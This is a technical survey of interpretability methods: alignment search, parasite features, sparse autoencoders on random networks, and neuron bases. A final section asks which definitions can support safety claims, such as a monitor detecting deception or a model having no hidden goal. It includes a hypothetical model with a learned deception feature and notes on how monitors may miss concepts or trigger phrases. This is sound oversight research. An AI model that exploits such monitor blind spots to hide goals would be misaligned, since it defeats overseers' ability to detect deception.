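Sutter and colleagues used distributed alignment search with three kinds of map to see which maps one can learn in practice. The simplest selected single neurons, the next was an orthogonal matrix, and the most flexible was a reversible residual network (RevNet), in which every step has an inverse.

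The first experiment used a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on the equality task. When the map was an orthogonal matrix, IIA for whether each pair matches fell sharply in the third layer, as in the earlier experiments, but with a RevNet it was near-perfect in all three layers. The finding that the two relations are easiest to locate in the first layer therefore depended on using only linear maps.

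In a second task, the contrast between two algorithms disappeared in the same way. "P and Q, or Q and R" always gives the same answer as "Q, and either P or R", but the intermediate variables differ. Orthogonal maps fitted the second algorithm better, especially in later layers, where IIA for the first approached 0.5. RevNets fitted both almost perfectly.

In the best of five runs, RevNets also reached over 80% on an equality network with random weights, where guessing gives about 50%. This network can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Most likely, the random layers preserve the information in the input and the map learned to compare the objects itself. It could learn this in training because every swap comes with the answer that the algorithm predicts.

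The language-model experiments used indirect object identification. After "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", the model should continue with "Anna". The hypothesised algorithm has one intermediate variable for whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Among the Pythia models tested, those with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, while those with 31 and 70 million did not. RevNets aligned the algorithm with all the trained models, though less accurately with the two smaller ones. When the models had random weights, the alignment was near-perfect at every size.

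In five further training runs of the 410-million-parameter model, one model never learned the task. For another, the researchers found no good alignment even with a RevNet, but they suspect they had trained the RevNet poorly.

### Can generalisation, linearity or simplicity supply the limit?

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but interpret it differently, as a stronger form of an old argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle. Putnam and Searle held that under naive accounts of computation, the claim that a physical system implements an algorithm is trivial. David Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also have the right causal relations to one another. The theorem shows that this reply also fails if any map may define the parts.

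They still count the result as implementation because the map gives perfect control. Anyone who has it can set one variable at a time and get the output that the algorithm predicts. But they hold that a claim of implementation can be true and explain little. A good explanation should also let us predict what the system will do in new cases and after further training. For example, a child who judges pairs of shapes and faces by comparing two relations should also succeed with arrows that point up or down. Likewise, an algorithm that the network carries out in its own terms should extend to new inputs.

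One experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this criterion. Their original test sentences were new but reused names from training. When they used entirely different names, they could no longer align the random-weight version of the 410-million-parameter model. They could still align the trained version, perfectly with a RevNet as the map and reasonably well with a linear map.

The equality task is less encouraging, because the random network scored over 80% even though the test swaps already involved new objects, since the objects are vectors drawn at random from a continuous range. Testing on new inputs can detect a map that has memorised its examples, but not one that has learned to do the task itself.

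Geiger, Harding and Icard also point out that the guaranteed maps were hard to learn. This was true for an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, where IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. A RevNet could fit 1,000 swaps with over 99% accuracy, but not 1.28 million. The RevNets did learn good maps for the other algorithms, so difficulty of learning doesn't reliably exclude false alignments.

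The evidence for linearity is better. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, the linear map's IIA roughly followed the model's performance, whereas the IIA of an eight-layer RevNet map was near-perfect from the start. Another reason to prefer linear maps is that later parts of a network can easily extract the information that a linear map can extract. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks have some.

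But the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues find the case for linearity intuitive but admit they can't formalize it. A researcher who allows only linear maps also can't use them to test whether the network's representations are linear.

That leaves simplicity, which could apply to the algorithm or to the map. One reason to expect simple algorithms, given by Geiger, Harding and Icard, is that systems that generalise well tend to compress what they learn. This counts against the algorithm that checks parity twice, but not against the one that the random Pythia models matched, which has a single intermediate variable.

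Preferring simple maps would help more, but it requires deciding how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Researchers faced the same problem with probes. A powerful probe can work out a concept from whatever information the activation preserves about the text, so its accuracy is weak evidence of what the network itself has computed. But if the probe is too weak, it can miss a concept that the network encodes in a complicated way.

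Sutter and colleagues describe several proposed solutions, none of which settled the dispute. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang controlled for a probe's capacity to memorise. In 2020 Pimentel and colleagues measured the whole trade-off between accuracy and complexity, while Voita and Titov scored probes by description length, which weighs accuracy against complexity. The same problem affects interventions, which had seemed to avoid it, because a flexible alignment map can compute a concept when it reads the activations and then write in whatever change produces the desired output.

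### Parasite features

Even a linear map can connect two things that the network keeps separate. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a false rule of English grammar, under which a male subject takes "is" and a female subject takes "are". A competent language model doesn't follow this rule, so no map should make the subject's gender control the verb.

Suppose we add to such a model a neuron that records gender, with −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't change the model's behaviour. Let g be its value, and let n be the activation along a direction that controls the verb, which is plural whenever n > 0. If all our subjects are singular, with n = −0.5, the activation (n, g) is (−0.5, −1) for "man" and (−0.5, 1) for "woman". We now copy one coordinate from "woman" into "man".

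| Coordinate copied | Activation after the swap | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| n | (−0.5, −1) | is |
| g | (−0.5, 1) | is |
| The one at 45 degrees to both, (n + g)/√2 | (0.5, 0) | are |

Swapping n or g between the two texts does not change the verb. Swapping the mixed coordinate does, because its value differs between the texts only through gender, but the swap also moves the activation along n. The reverse swap takes "woman" to (−1.5, 0), which keeps the verb singular. So every swap between the genders follows the false rule, even though gender affects nothing in this model. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a coordinate a parasite feature.

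The example needs only a rotation, but other linear maps make parasites easier to build. Swapping one coordinate of an invertible linear map always has the form

h′ = h_base + ⟨r, h_source − h_base⟩ w,

where r is the direction along which the map reads and w the direction along which it writes. A rotation must read and write along the same direction. A general linear map only needs ⟨r, w⟩ = 1, so it can read pure gender with r = (0, 1) and write along w = (λ, 1). Going from "man" to "woman" then raises n by 2λ, and a large enough λ makes any verb plural.

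Sutter, Yao and colleagues formalize this as a theorem. Suppose one direction separates two classes of text and another, not parallel to it, controls an output. If the texts in each class lie close enough together along the first direction, there is a linear map for which swaps between classes change the output and swaps within a class do not. Rotations can do the same under stricter conditions.

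The theorem also requires the unmodified network to give the same answers as the algorithm, though its list of assumptions omits this condition. Swapping a text with itself changes nothing, so a perfect score is impossible if those answers differ. The English model fails this condition because it writes "is" after "woman". A parasite can therefore reproduce the false rule for swaps between genders but not for every swap.

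#### Agreement, addition and sentiment

In their experiments, Sutter, Yao and colleagues applied a rotation followed by an invertible linear map on two coordinates, then swapped one of the two. These maps are only slightly more flexible than rotations. In Pythia-1B, they made the subject's gender control the verb's number across layers, and their effects were consistently stronger than those of rotations alone.

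Their addition experiment is more worrying because it involves a variable that researchers had reason to expect. Adding 38 and 45 requires carrying a 1 from the ones column, while adding 21 and 34 requires no carry. Replacing the first sum's carry value with the second's should therefore change the answer from 83 to 73. Llama-3.1-8B solves over 99% of such problems, but earlier researchers had failed to find its carry variable with rotations. The slightly more flexible maps appeared to find it.

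Sutter, Yao and colleagues then trained maps for rules under which the carry changes the answer by a number other than 10, such as 7. For every number from 1 to 10, the swaps gave the predicted answer at least 96.6% of the time. Nine of these ten rules are wrong for ordinary addition, so success with 10 is poor evidence that the map found the carry.

Deleting the two-dimensional subspace the map uses also made little difference. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left it at 99.12% on average (standard deviation 0.13). The small drop suggests that the model doesn't rely on this subspace, although language models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. Llama may still represent the carry elsewhere, perhaps nonlinearly.

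In a third experiment, Llama read sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and judged their sentiment. The researchers trained a map to treat entertainment as positive and food as negative, so that a sentence's topic would control its sentiment. On test sentences whose nouns and adjectives were all absent from training, swaps between the two topics raised the probability of the intended label relative to the other about 37-fold. Generalising to new words therefore does not rule out a parasite.

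Plotting the plane that the map uses can help. Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved activations to points across this plane and recorded the output. For real agreement between subject and verb, the unmodified singular and plural texts already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the parasites, the unmodified texts lay in a middle region where the output didn't change, and the direction that separated these texts was at right angles to the direction that controlled the output.

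This geometry is only a sign of parasitism. The definition requires the two directions to be causally independent, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues define independence only informally. Gender and verb number are clearly unrelated in English, but independence could be hard to judge for less familiar variables.

### The dispute over illusory subspaces

Makelov and colleagues described a similar problem in 2024. In their interpretability illusions, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues summarise them, one direction separates the inputs without affecting the output, while a second, dormant direction affects the output without separating the inputs. Swapping activations along a direction between the two changes the network's behaviour. Makelov and colleagues considered such a direction unfaithful to the network because part of it has no effect on the output.

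Wu and colleagues replied that a faithful representation can also have an inert part. Suppose a network stores sentiment along (1, 1) and the next layer uses only the first coordinate. The second coordinate has no effect, but the network still stores sentiment along (1, 1), and swapping along that direction is a reasonable way to change sentiment.

This reply doesn't justify parasite features. A language model may use its gender direction to choose between "he" and "she", so that direction need not be inert. The mistake is to join it to an unrelated direction for verb number. Checking for activations that never occur naturally might not expose this mistake. The direction for verb number is active whenever the subject is plural, so a swap can give "man" an activation that normally occurs in other texts.

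### Assumptions about the concepts

The proposed remedies so far mostly restrict the map or the algorithm, but identifiability theory also restricts how the concepts vary. By the intersection rule of Squires and Ravikumar, an ambiguity remains only if it is compatible with both the permitted maps and the permitted distributions of concepts. An assumption about the concepts can therefore rule out solutions that would remain if any linear map were permitted.

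For example, the map of the parasite that reads along (0, 1) and writes along (λ, 1) has the coordinates g and n − λg. A swap replaces g and holds the second coordinate fixed, so n changes by λ for every unit change in g. If gender and number vary independently across the texts, the covariance of the two coordinates is −λVar(g), which is zero only if λ = 0. Requiring uncorrelated coordinates therefore rules out this parasite when λ is not zero, even though its map is linear and its swaps work. (Ruling out the 45-degree rotation may require full independence, as with the four points in the first section.) The lookup table fails as well, because each of its coordinates determines the other.

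Requiring uncorrelated coordinates recovers gender and number only if the two are uncorrelated in the data. If feminine subjects are more often plural, the requirement instead selects λ = Cov(n, g)/Var(g), which gives a parasite. Pairs of texts that differ only in gender avoid this problem. Each pair changes one of the true coordinates but both coordinates of the parasite, so a preference for sparse changes selects λ = 0.

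Evidence about the concepts can even remove the need to restrict the map to linear functions, as in Rajendran and colleagues' theorem about filtered datasets.

None of these assumptions shows that the network uses a concept, so interventions are still necessary. They are a better test if the researcher fixes the coordinates beforehand, without looking at the network's outputs. Distributed alignment search instead fits the coordinates to the outputs that the algorithm predicts. In the model with the extra neuron, swapping a gender coordinate identified from the texts alone would leave the verb unchanged, so the false rule would fail the test.

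## Whether the recovered concepts belong to the data or to the model

A latent factor belongs to the world that produced a text and would exist without any language model, whereas a causal variable belongs to a network's computation and need not correspond to anything in the world. SAE latents fall between the two because they are fitted to activations, and an activation a = f(x) depends on both the text x and the network f. A latent that responds to French could therefore reflect a distinction that the network learned and uses, or a regularity of the text that is present in the activations but that the network doesn't use.

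Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, adopt a criterion from Freiesleben. For a part of a model to represent a concept, it must become active when the concept occurs in the input, and manipulating it must change the role that the concept plays in the prediction. Researchers usually name SAE latents using only the first condition. A language model reads passages on which a latent is active and writes a description, and a second test measures how well the description predicts where the latent is active.

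### The case that SAEs describe the dataset

An interpretability researcher's post, *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features…*, gives two hypothetical examples of the problem. In the first, a model's training data excluded Wikipedia, but we train an SAE on the model's activations for text that includes it. The SAE will probably find a latent for Wikipedia's citation syntax, because such a latent helps reconstruct the activations for those articles. But the model never saw that syntax in training, so it never learned a dedicated direction for it.

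In the second example, a model plays the games Civilization and Risk, and an SAE finds a latent for strategic deception, but the model has no such feature. Its deception comes from a more general feature for power dynamics. Suppose the first coordinate of the activation represents power dynamics and the second represents playing a game. Deceptive moves then have activation (1, 1) and honest moves have (0, 1). A latent with direction (1, 1)/√2 scores 1.41 on deceptive moves and 0.71 on honest ones, so a threshold of 1 separates them. If the model later deceives someone in an email, the activation is (1, 0) and the score is 0.71, so the latent doesn't activate.

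The objection is to SAE latents that exist because a concept is common in the data, not because the model uses it. It doesn't apply when an SAE misses a concept because the concept was absent from its training data. Training the SAE on the model's own training data wouldn't resolve the objection, since a model doesn't have to use every common pattern in that data.

One reply is that SAEs are simply a useful tool for describing and manipulating activations, so their latents don't have to be the model's own units. The author accepts that view, but researchers often make the stronger claim that the latents are the terms in which the model represents the world. One could also reply that the Wikipedia latent isn't entirely foreign to the model. The network has to encode the citations somehow, presumably with directions it already had for brackets, links and dates, and the latent describes that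 combination. As in the "blue square" case, the latent accurately describes a cluster of activations, but later layers may use only the individual directions.

The post proposes a test to settle the matter. Someone receives five real SAE latents and five made-up ones with similar properties, and has to use the network's weights to tell which are real, with no dataset and at most one prompt. This is possible in toy models of superposition, because training arranges the weights around the features. The evidence for language models is only indirect, such as experiments from 2024 in which changing activations along SAE latents had unusual effects on the output. The author doubts that these experiments would distinguish an SAE's latents from an arbitrary decomposition of the same activations.

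### Networks with random weights

A simpler control is to apply the same method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Probes, SAEs and even causal analyses have produced plausible explanations of such networks, as the flexible alignment maps did for random Pythia models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem as a 2009 brain-scanning study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotion, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives.

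Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on five versions of each model:

- the normal trained model
- a copy with every weight redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained matrix
- the same, but with the trained word embeddings left in place
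- the model as it was before its first training step
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each word's embedding, so that the same word never has the same vector twice

For each SAE, they sampled 100 latents and had a language model describe them. They then gave the language model passages with some tokens marked, and it judged from the description whether the latent was active on those tokens. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the version with noise inputs scored close to chance. Reconstruction quality followed a similar pattern.

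The noise version was bound to fail, because no description of the text can predict a response to noise. Its failure still confirms that the scoring procedure doesn't give every latent a high score. The results suggest that in the largest model the score depended on whether the text's structure reached the activations, and hardly at all on whether the weights had been trained.

Sparse structure in the data can survive random weights. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse sum, x = Dz, with dictionary D and code z. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, a sparse sum with the same code and a different dictionary, so an SAE could recover z from either x or Wx. Words are natural candidates for z, since each occurs rarely. The architecture may also create some sparsity of its own. When Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian noise through a small random network with ReLUs, an SAE could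 reconstruct the outputs with sparser codes than the inputs. They leave open whether the data or the architecture matters more in transformers.

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if the latents became more abstract. In randomised models it stayed low, because most latents responded to one or a few tokens. Such a latent, for example one for the word "Paris", can be described very well in any network that keeps words distinguishable.

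Some comparisons did favour trained networks. Randomised versions of the smallest Pythia models scored noticeably worse than the trained versions, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had found a clear gap. SAEs also recovered much more about chess from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because its concepts occur sparsely and correspond to words, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be sparse. Their experiment therefore shows that a good average description score is not evidence of learned computation, but it does not show how many of a trained network's latents reflect such computation.

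### Dictionaries with random parts

Randomising the network doesn't test whether the SAE has learned anything. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues examined that question in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), starting with artificial data. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. The SAEs had exactly as many latents as there were feature directions, and their sparsity matched the data.

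When all features were equally common, three of the four architectures tested explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the 3,200 features. One of them, BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active latents across a batch, found 3. Ordinary TopK, which fixes the number for each activation, found 99.9%. The data therefore contained enough information to determine the features, but the other three architectures reached a different solution that reconstructed the activations fairly well.

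In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four architectures then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features, while the other three found only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. In the distribution Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all occurrences. An SAE can therefore reconstruct much of the data without finding the less common features.

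Their second test used real activations from Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. They compared normal SAEs with three restricted kinds:

- **Frozen decoder:** the atoms keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns which of them to use.
- **Frozen encoder:** the directions that determine when each latent is active stay random, while the thresholds and atoms can change.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the atoms can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

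The soft-frozen SAEs did almost as well as normal ones on two measures. With about 160 active latents, they explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for normal SAEs, and their descriptions scored 0.88, against 0.90. On a causal editing test, soft-frozen SAEs scored up to 0.78 and normal ones 0.72 to 0.74. The test involves learning which latents to copy from "Tokyo" into "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says its inhabitants speak French.

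However, a soft-frozen atom can still change a lot during training. Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, it can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting value. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The near-tie between soft-frozen and normal SAEs is therefore weaker evidence against learned dictionaries than it would be if the soft-frozen atoms had stayed random.

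The stricter versions did clearly worse on some measures, explaining only 58% to 60% of the variance and scoring between 0.57 and 0.63 on causal editing. But SAEs with frozen atoms matched normal ones, at 0.70, on a test that predicts a known concept from the single best latent. This test uses only the code, and the encoder that produces the code was still free to learn. Even SAEs with frozen encoders scored 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of random latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

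So normal SAEs learn something that random ones lack, and reconstruction and editing can detect it. But a good score for descriptions or probing is not enough to show that an SAE has found the network's features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not of SAEs themselves. A better evaluation may be hard to find. Chiaburu and colleagues found that the standard interpretability measures for SAEs in vision models don't correlate with one another.

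### Detecting a known concept and controlling it

When concepts are labelled, researchers can apply both parts of Freiesleben's criterion to the same latent. *From Isolation to Entanglement* does this with its corpus of sentences labelled for sentiment, domain, voice and tense. The researchers trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B while progressively increasing how often two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together.

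Linear probes, which used labels, identified the concepts best until the correlation between concepts reached 0.9. Among the methods without labels, TopK SAEs and sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs) did best. SSAE scores stayed level even when two concepts were perfectly correlated and could no longer be distinguished using the data, because a coordinate that mixes two concepts can still correlate with each.

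Most latents predicted only one of the four concepts. Each concept was spread across several latents, and a probe's accuracy generally stopped improving at about ten. The researchers therefore expected that steering a latent would sometimes fail to change its concept but would rarely change the others.

To test this, they set the best latent for each concept value to five times its maximum and used probes on the final layer to measure the effects. They defined selectivity as the size of the intended change divided by the total size of the changes in all values of the other three concepts. The table gives the average selectivity for two strengths of correlation in the SAE's training data.

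| SAE | Pythia, correlation 0.1 | Pythia, correlation 0.9 | Gemma, correlation 0.1 | Gemma, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

In every case the unintended changes add up to more than the intended one, though the measure is strict because it sums many small effects. When the target is a sentiment, the other concepts have eight values between them, so a selectivity of 0.45 means that each of those values changes on average about 28% as much as the target. That is still far from the clean separation the first tests suggested.

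The latents didn't interfere with each other: steering two at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. But each latent had side effects of its own, so showing that two latents don't interact is no evidence that either controls only one concept. The paper connects its results to a finding by Arad and colleagues that the latents that detect a concept in the input are almost entirely different from those that control it in the output. A latent could therefore accurately track a concept in the data but be a poor means of controlling the model's output.

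*From Isolation to Entanglement* also cites the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark and two similar benchmarks as evidence that SAEs generally do worse on known concepts than simple supervised methods, such as probes and differences between average activations. The better results of supervised methods don't show that the concepts belong to the model, because the labels come from the researcher.

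#### A counter that does nothing

In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) found a striking gap between detection and control. They trained small transformers on artificial languages, including one of arithmetic expressions in which each operator comes before its arguments. To write a valid expression, a network must keep track of how many more arguments the expression needs. The trained networks produced valid strings more than 99% of the time.

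One SAE latent was active exactly when one more expression was needed, which looks like part of the network's counter. Menon and colleagues fixed this latent at its maximum, zero and minus its maximum while the network completed unfinished expressions. In their examples, the network needed four, one, two and eight more expressions, and it produced exactly that many under every setting. Changing a latent for adjectives in a simple version of English likewise had essentially no effect on which parts of speech the network produced.

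The network must still track the count somehow, since the language requires it. The null result rules out only that this latent alone carries the count. The latent could be a by-product of the real counter, or one of several copies, in which case the network could still use the others after one was changed. The choice of SAE also mattered. For the same language, TopK SAEs preserved valid output 99.9% of the time without normalisation and never with one form of it. Menon and colleagues propose training SAEs with an extra term that rewards causal effects. In their preliminary tests, this often produced latents that influenced the output.

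#### Whether a latent is necessary

Some latents do affect the model's output. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied latents that respond to one word and its variants, so there is little doubt about what they detect. They deleted such latents in every layer of several models and measured the logit of the corresponding token. It fell significantly in 178 of the 208 combinations of layer, model and SAE.

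The size of the effect varied a lot. Deleting a latent for a number lowered the logit by 0.52 on average, which cut the token's odds by about 41%. For ordinary nouns, the largest group, the average drop was 0.06, which cut the odds by about 6%, and only 13% of the latents changed the logit by more than 0.1.

The effect also depended on the SAE family, a set of SAEs trained with the same recipe. Deleting latents from the GemmaScope and BatchTopK families did lasting damage. With LlamaScope, the token returned to within twice its original rank 96% to 98% of the time. Cho and colleagues report that such differences appear even between SAEs trained on the same base model, and that the activation function doesn't explain them. If one SAE stores a word in a single latent and another spreads it over several, deleting one latent will have different effects even in the same network. Whether a latent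 is necessary then depends partly on the SAE, so a causal test of a single latent can't by itself show that the latent is a unit of the model.

### Neurons as an alternative

Researchers could avoid the learned dictionary by using units the network already has. In each transformer block, an MLP layer computes h = σ(Wx + b), where σ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each entry, and adds Vh to the activation. The entries of h are the layer's neurons, and each column of V is the fixed vector that one neuron adds.

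The function σ makes these coordinates special. Suppose σ is a ReLU and we want to re-express the neurons with an invertible matrix T, without changing the form of the layer. We then need

ReLU(Tz) = T ReLU(z) for every z.

Let eᵢ be the vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. Setting z = eᵢ shows that T has no negative entries. Setting z = eᵢ − eⱼ gives max(Tᵣᵢ − Tᵣⱼ, 0) = Tᵣᵢ in every row r, so if Tᵣᵢ is positive, Tᵣⱼ must be zero. Each row therefore has exactly one non-zero entry, and that entry is positive. This means T can only reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number.

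Many current language models use gated neurons, which multiply SiLU(g·x) by u·x, where SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. Reversing the signs of both u and the neuron's output vector leaves the neuron's contribution to the layer's output unchanged, so the sign is arbitrary for these neurons as well.

Learned dictionaries have no comparable guarantee of uniqueness, since they differ between training runs. Neurons are also fixed by the weights alone, without reference to any dataset, as called for in the post on SAE features. But this uniqueness applies to the neurons inside MLP layers and not to the activations that pass between blocks, where no activation function singles out the coordinates. It also holds only for a given set of weights, so retraining could produce different neurons. The neurons of an untrained network are just as unique, so uniqueness isn't evidence that neurons are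 meaningful.

Most researchers gave up on neurons as units of meaning because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) described the neuron as an unnatural unit for human understanding, citing one in the vision model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find some of the original evidence, now attributes InceptionV1's confusing neurons to flaws in its architecture and to weak tools. Ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the model's size and training data unchanged, made 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret.

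Cammarata counts the positive and negative activations of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B separately. Roughly 90% of these have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures grew from a single starting point. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

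These percentages are preliminary, and they depend on what counts as a single job. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it has more jobs if weak activations are included. Cammarata warns against taking the exact figures too seriously.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons add to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases, it promotes the word "John", as in John the Ripper and the apostle John. The neuron looks like a mixture of unrelated concepts when judged by its inputs, but it has the same effect on the output. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

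That figure measures something different from Cammarata's 90%. A neuron could add one concept in each context and different ones in different contexts, and it would still pass Shone and Dunlap's test. Neither result shows that each concept has its own neuron. Shone and Dunlap usually had to alter many neurons before a model misstated a fact. Most of those neurons represented something related to the fact, so they can be interpreted individually, but no single neuron represented the whole fact. When a concept is spread over many clean neurons, we still need to explain how they combine, and the uniqueness of the neurons doesn't explain that.

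The number of neurons involved may also limit what people can follow. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that MLP neurons give as sparse a basis as SAEs for tracing circuits. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues also describe neurons as sparse units in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. In one model they studied, the parts of each layer selected for a token contain 4,096 neurons, and keeping only the strongest 320 raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%.

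inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number grew about twentyfold. Larger models are therefore sparser in proportion, while a complete account of one prediction involves many more neurons.

The weights determine which neurons there are, but researchers usually name a neuron from the texts that activate it most. Its label can therefore belong to the data even when the neuron itself belongs to the model. For example, the automated description of the neuron that promotes "John" does not mention John.

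## Which definition can support which safety claim

A label that describes the data better than it describes the network can still help someone find suspicious transcripts. The same label would be poor evidence that a model has no hidden goal. How much a definition of "concept" must deliver depends on the claim it has to support, and safety work involves at least five:

1. A monitor will detect a property, such as deception, when it occurs.
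2. Steering will change one behaviour and no others.
3. The model no longer has some capability, such as knowing how to make a weapon.
4. The model has no hidden goal.
5. A finding will carry over to new inputs or to a new version of the model.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues suggest matching each task to the weakest sufficient guarantee. Classification needs only an affine guarantee, which preserves flat boundaries between classes. Steering may need only a blockwise guarantee, because related concepts can share a subspace. Editing a single item of knowledge needs an elementwise guarantee. They have not proved this matching, and they leave it to experiments to find how weak a guarantee can be before steering or editing becomes unreliable.

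The proposal doesn't cover absence or transfer. It also concerns only uniqueness, which at most carries a property from one solution to another. For example, an affine guarantee can't make deception linearly readable if it isn't already. The table extends the proposal to all five claims and adds the other evidence each one needs.

| Claim | Weakest sufficient guarantee | Further evidence | Definitions that can supply both |
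|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor will detect a property | Affine for a monitor trained with labels; elementwise for one that reads a single named coordinate | The property is linearly readable on the inputs the monitor will see | Directions and latent factors; SAE latents if the elementwise guarantee holds |
| Steering will change one behaviour only | Blockwise | Interventions that change the target while other behaviours stay the same | Causal variables; the others once they pass the same interventions |
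| The model no longer has a capability | Blockwise to delete a whole block; elementwise to delete one item in it | No other part of the network can supply the capability | Causal variables, in a model that covers every route |
| The model has no hidden goal | Any bijection, since it loses no information | The description omits nothing that could affect behaviour on any relevant input | None at present |
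| A finding will carry over | Whatever the original claim needed, across both settings | The assumptions behind it hold in the new setting | Latent factors that vary in both settings; otherwise only a new test |

A blockwise guarantee helps only someone who sets or deletes the whole block, as the theorem about blocks requires.

The requirement in the last row is the hardest to meet for a new model version. Roeder, Metz and Kingma's theorem relates the activations of two models by a linear map if the models make the same predictions, but developers release a new version because its predictions differ. In causal inference, the theory of transportability states when an effect measured in one population also holds in another. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues point out that interpretability research has largely not adopted this theory.

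Nelson and colleagues call run-to-run stability a "bare minimum" for SAEs, given their use in steering and oversight. That standard seems right for anyone who retrains the SAE or treats its latents as the model's own concepts. But a lab that trains one SAE, freezes it and tests a latent as a monitor for the same model doesn't need a second SAE to reproduce that latent.

### Two factors and a 30-degree rotation

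Let sentiment s₁ and topic s₂ be uncorrelated with variance 1, and suppose a method returns latents that mix them by 30 degrees:

z₁ = 0.866s₁ + 0.5s₂ and z₂ = −0.5s₁ + 0.866s₂.

A linear sentiment monitor loses no accuracy if it is retrained on these latents, because s₁ = 0.866z₁ − 0.5z₂. A monitor that treats z₁ alone as sentiment has a correlation of 0.866 with true sentiment, which would pass most checks. But it would score a hostile piece that is very clearly about science, with s = (−1, 2), as mildly enthusiastic, because z₁ = 0.13.

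Suppose someone now tries to erase sentiment by setting z₁ to zero. Converting back to the original factors gives

s₁′ = 0.25s₁ − 0.433s₂ and s₂′ = 0.75s₂ − 0.433s₁.

The new sentiment value is a quarter of the old one minus 0.433 times the old topic value. The new topic value is three quarters of the old one minus 0.433 times the old sentiment value. An enthusiastic piece on science, with sentiment and topic values of (1, 1), becomes (−0.18, 0.32), so later layers would process it as slightly hostile.

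The result is even worse for a claim that sentiment has been removed. Only z₂ is left after the deletion, and a linear probe on z₂ can still explain 25% of the variance in sentiment. If each factor is either +1 or −1, the four kinds of text have different z₂ values (0.37, −1.37, 1.37 and −0.37), so a nonlinear probe can still recover sentiment perfectly. The later layers of a network are also nonlinear, so they could recover it too.

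Steering has the same problem, since adding 1 to z₁ raises sentiment by 0.866 and topic by 0.5. Pairs of texts that differ only in sentiment can solve it, because their latents differ by a multiple of (0.866, −0.5), and adding that vector changes sentiment alone. Such pairs can therefore make up for a missing guarantee in steering, as labels do in monitoring.

### Why absence needs completeness

A description of a network is complete for some behaviour if it includes everything in the network that can change that behaviour. Completeness and uniqueness are independent. A sparse shift autoencoder that meets all its assumptions recovers its concepts uniquely, but it leaves out a trigger phrase that never differs between the two inputs in a pair. A layer's raw activations contain all the information in that layer, but there are infinitely many equivalent ways to write them.

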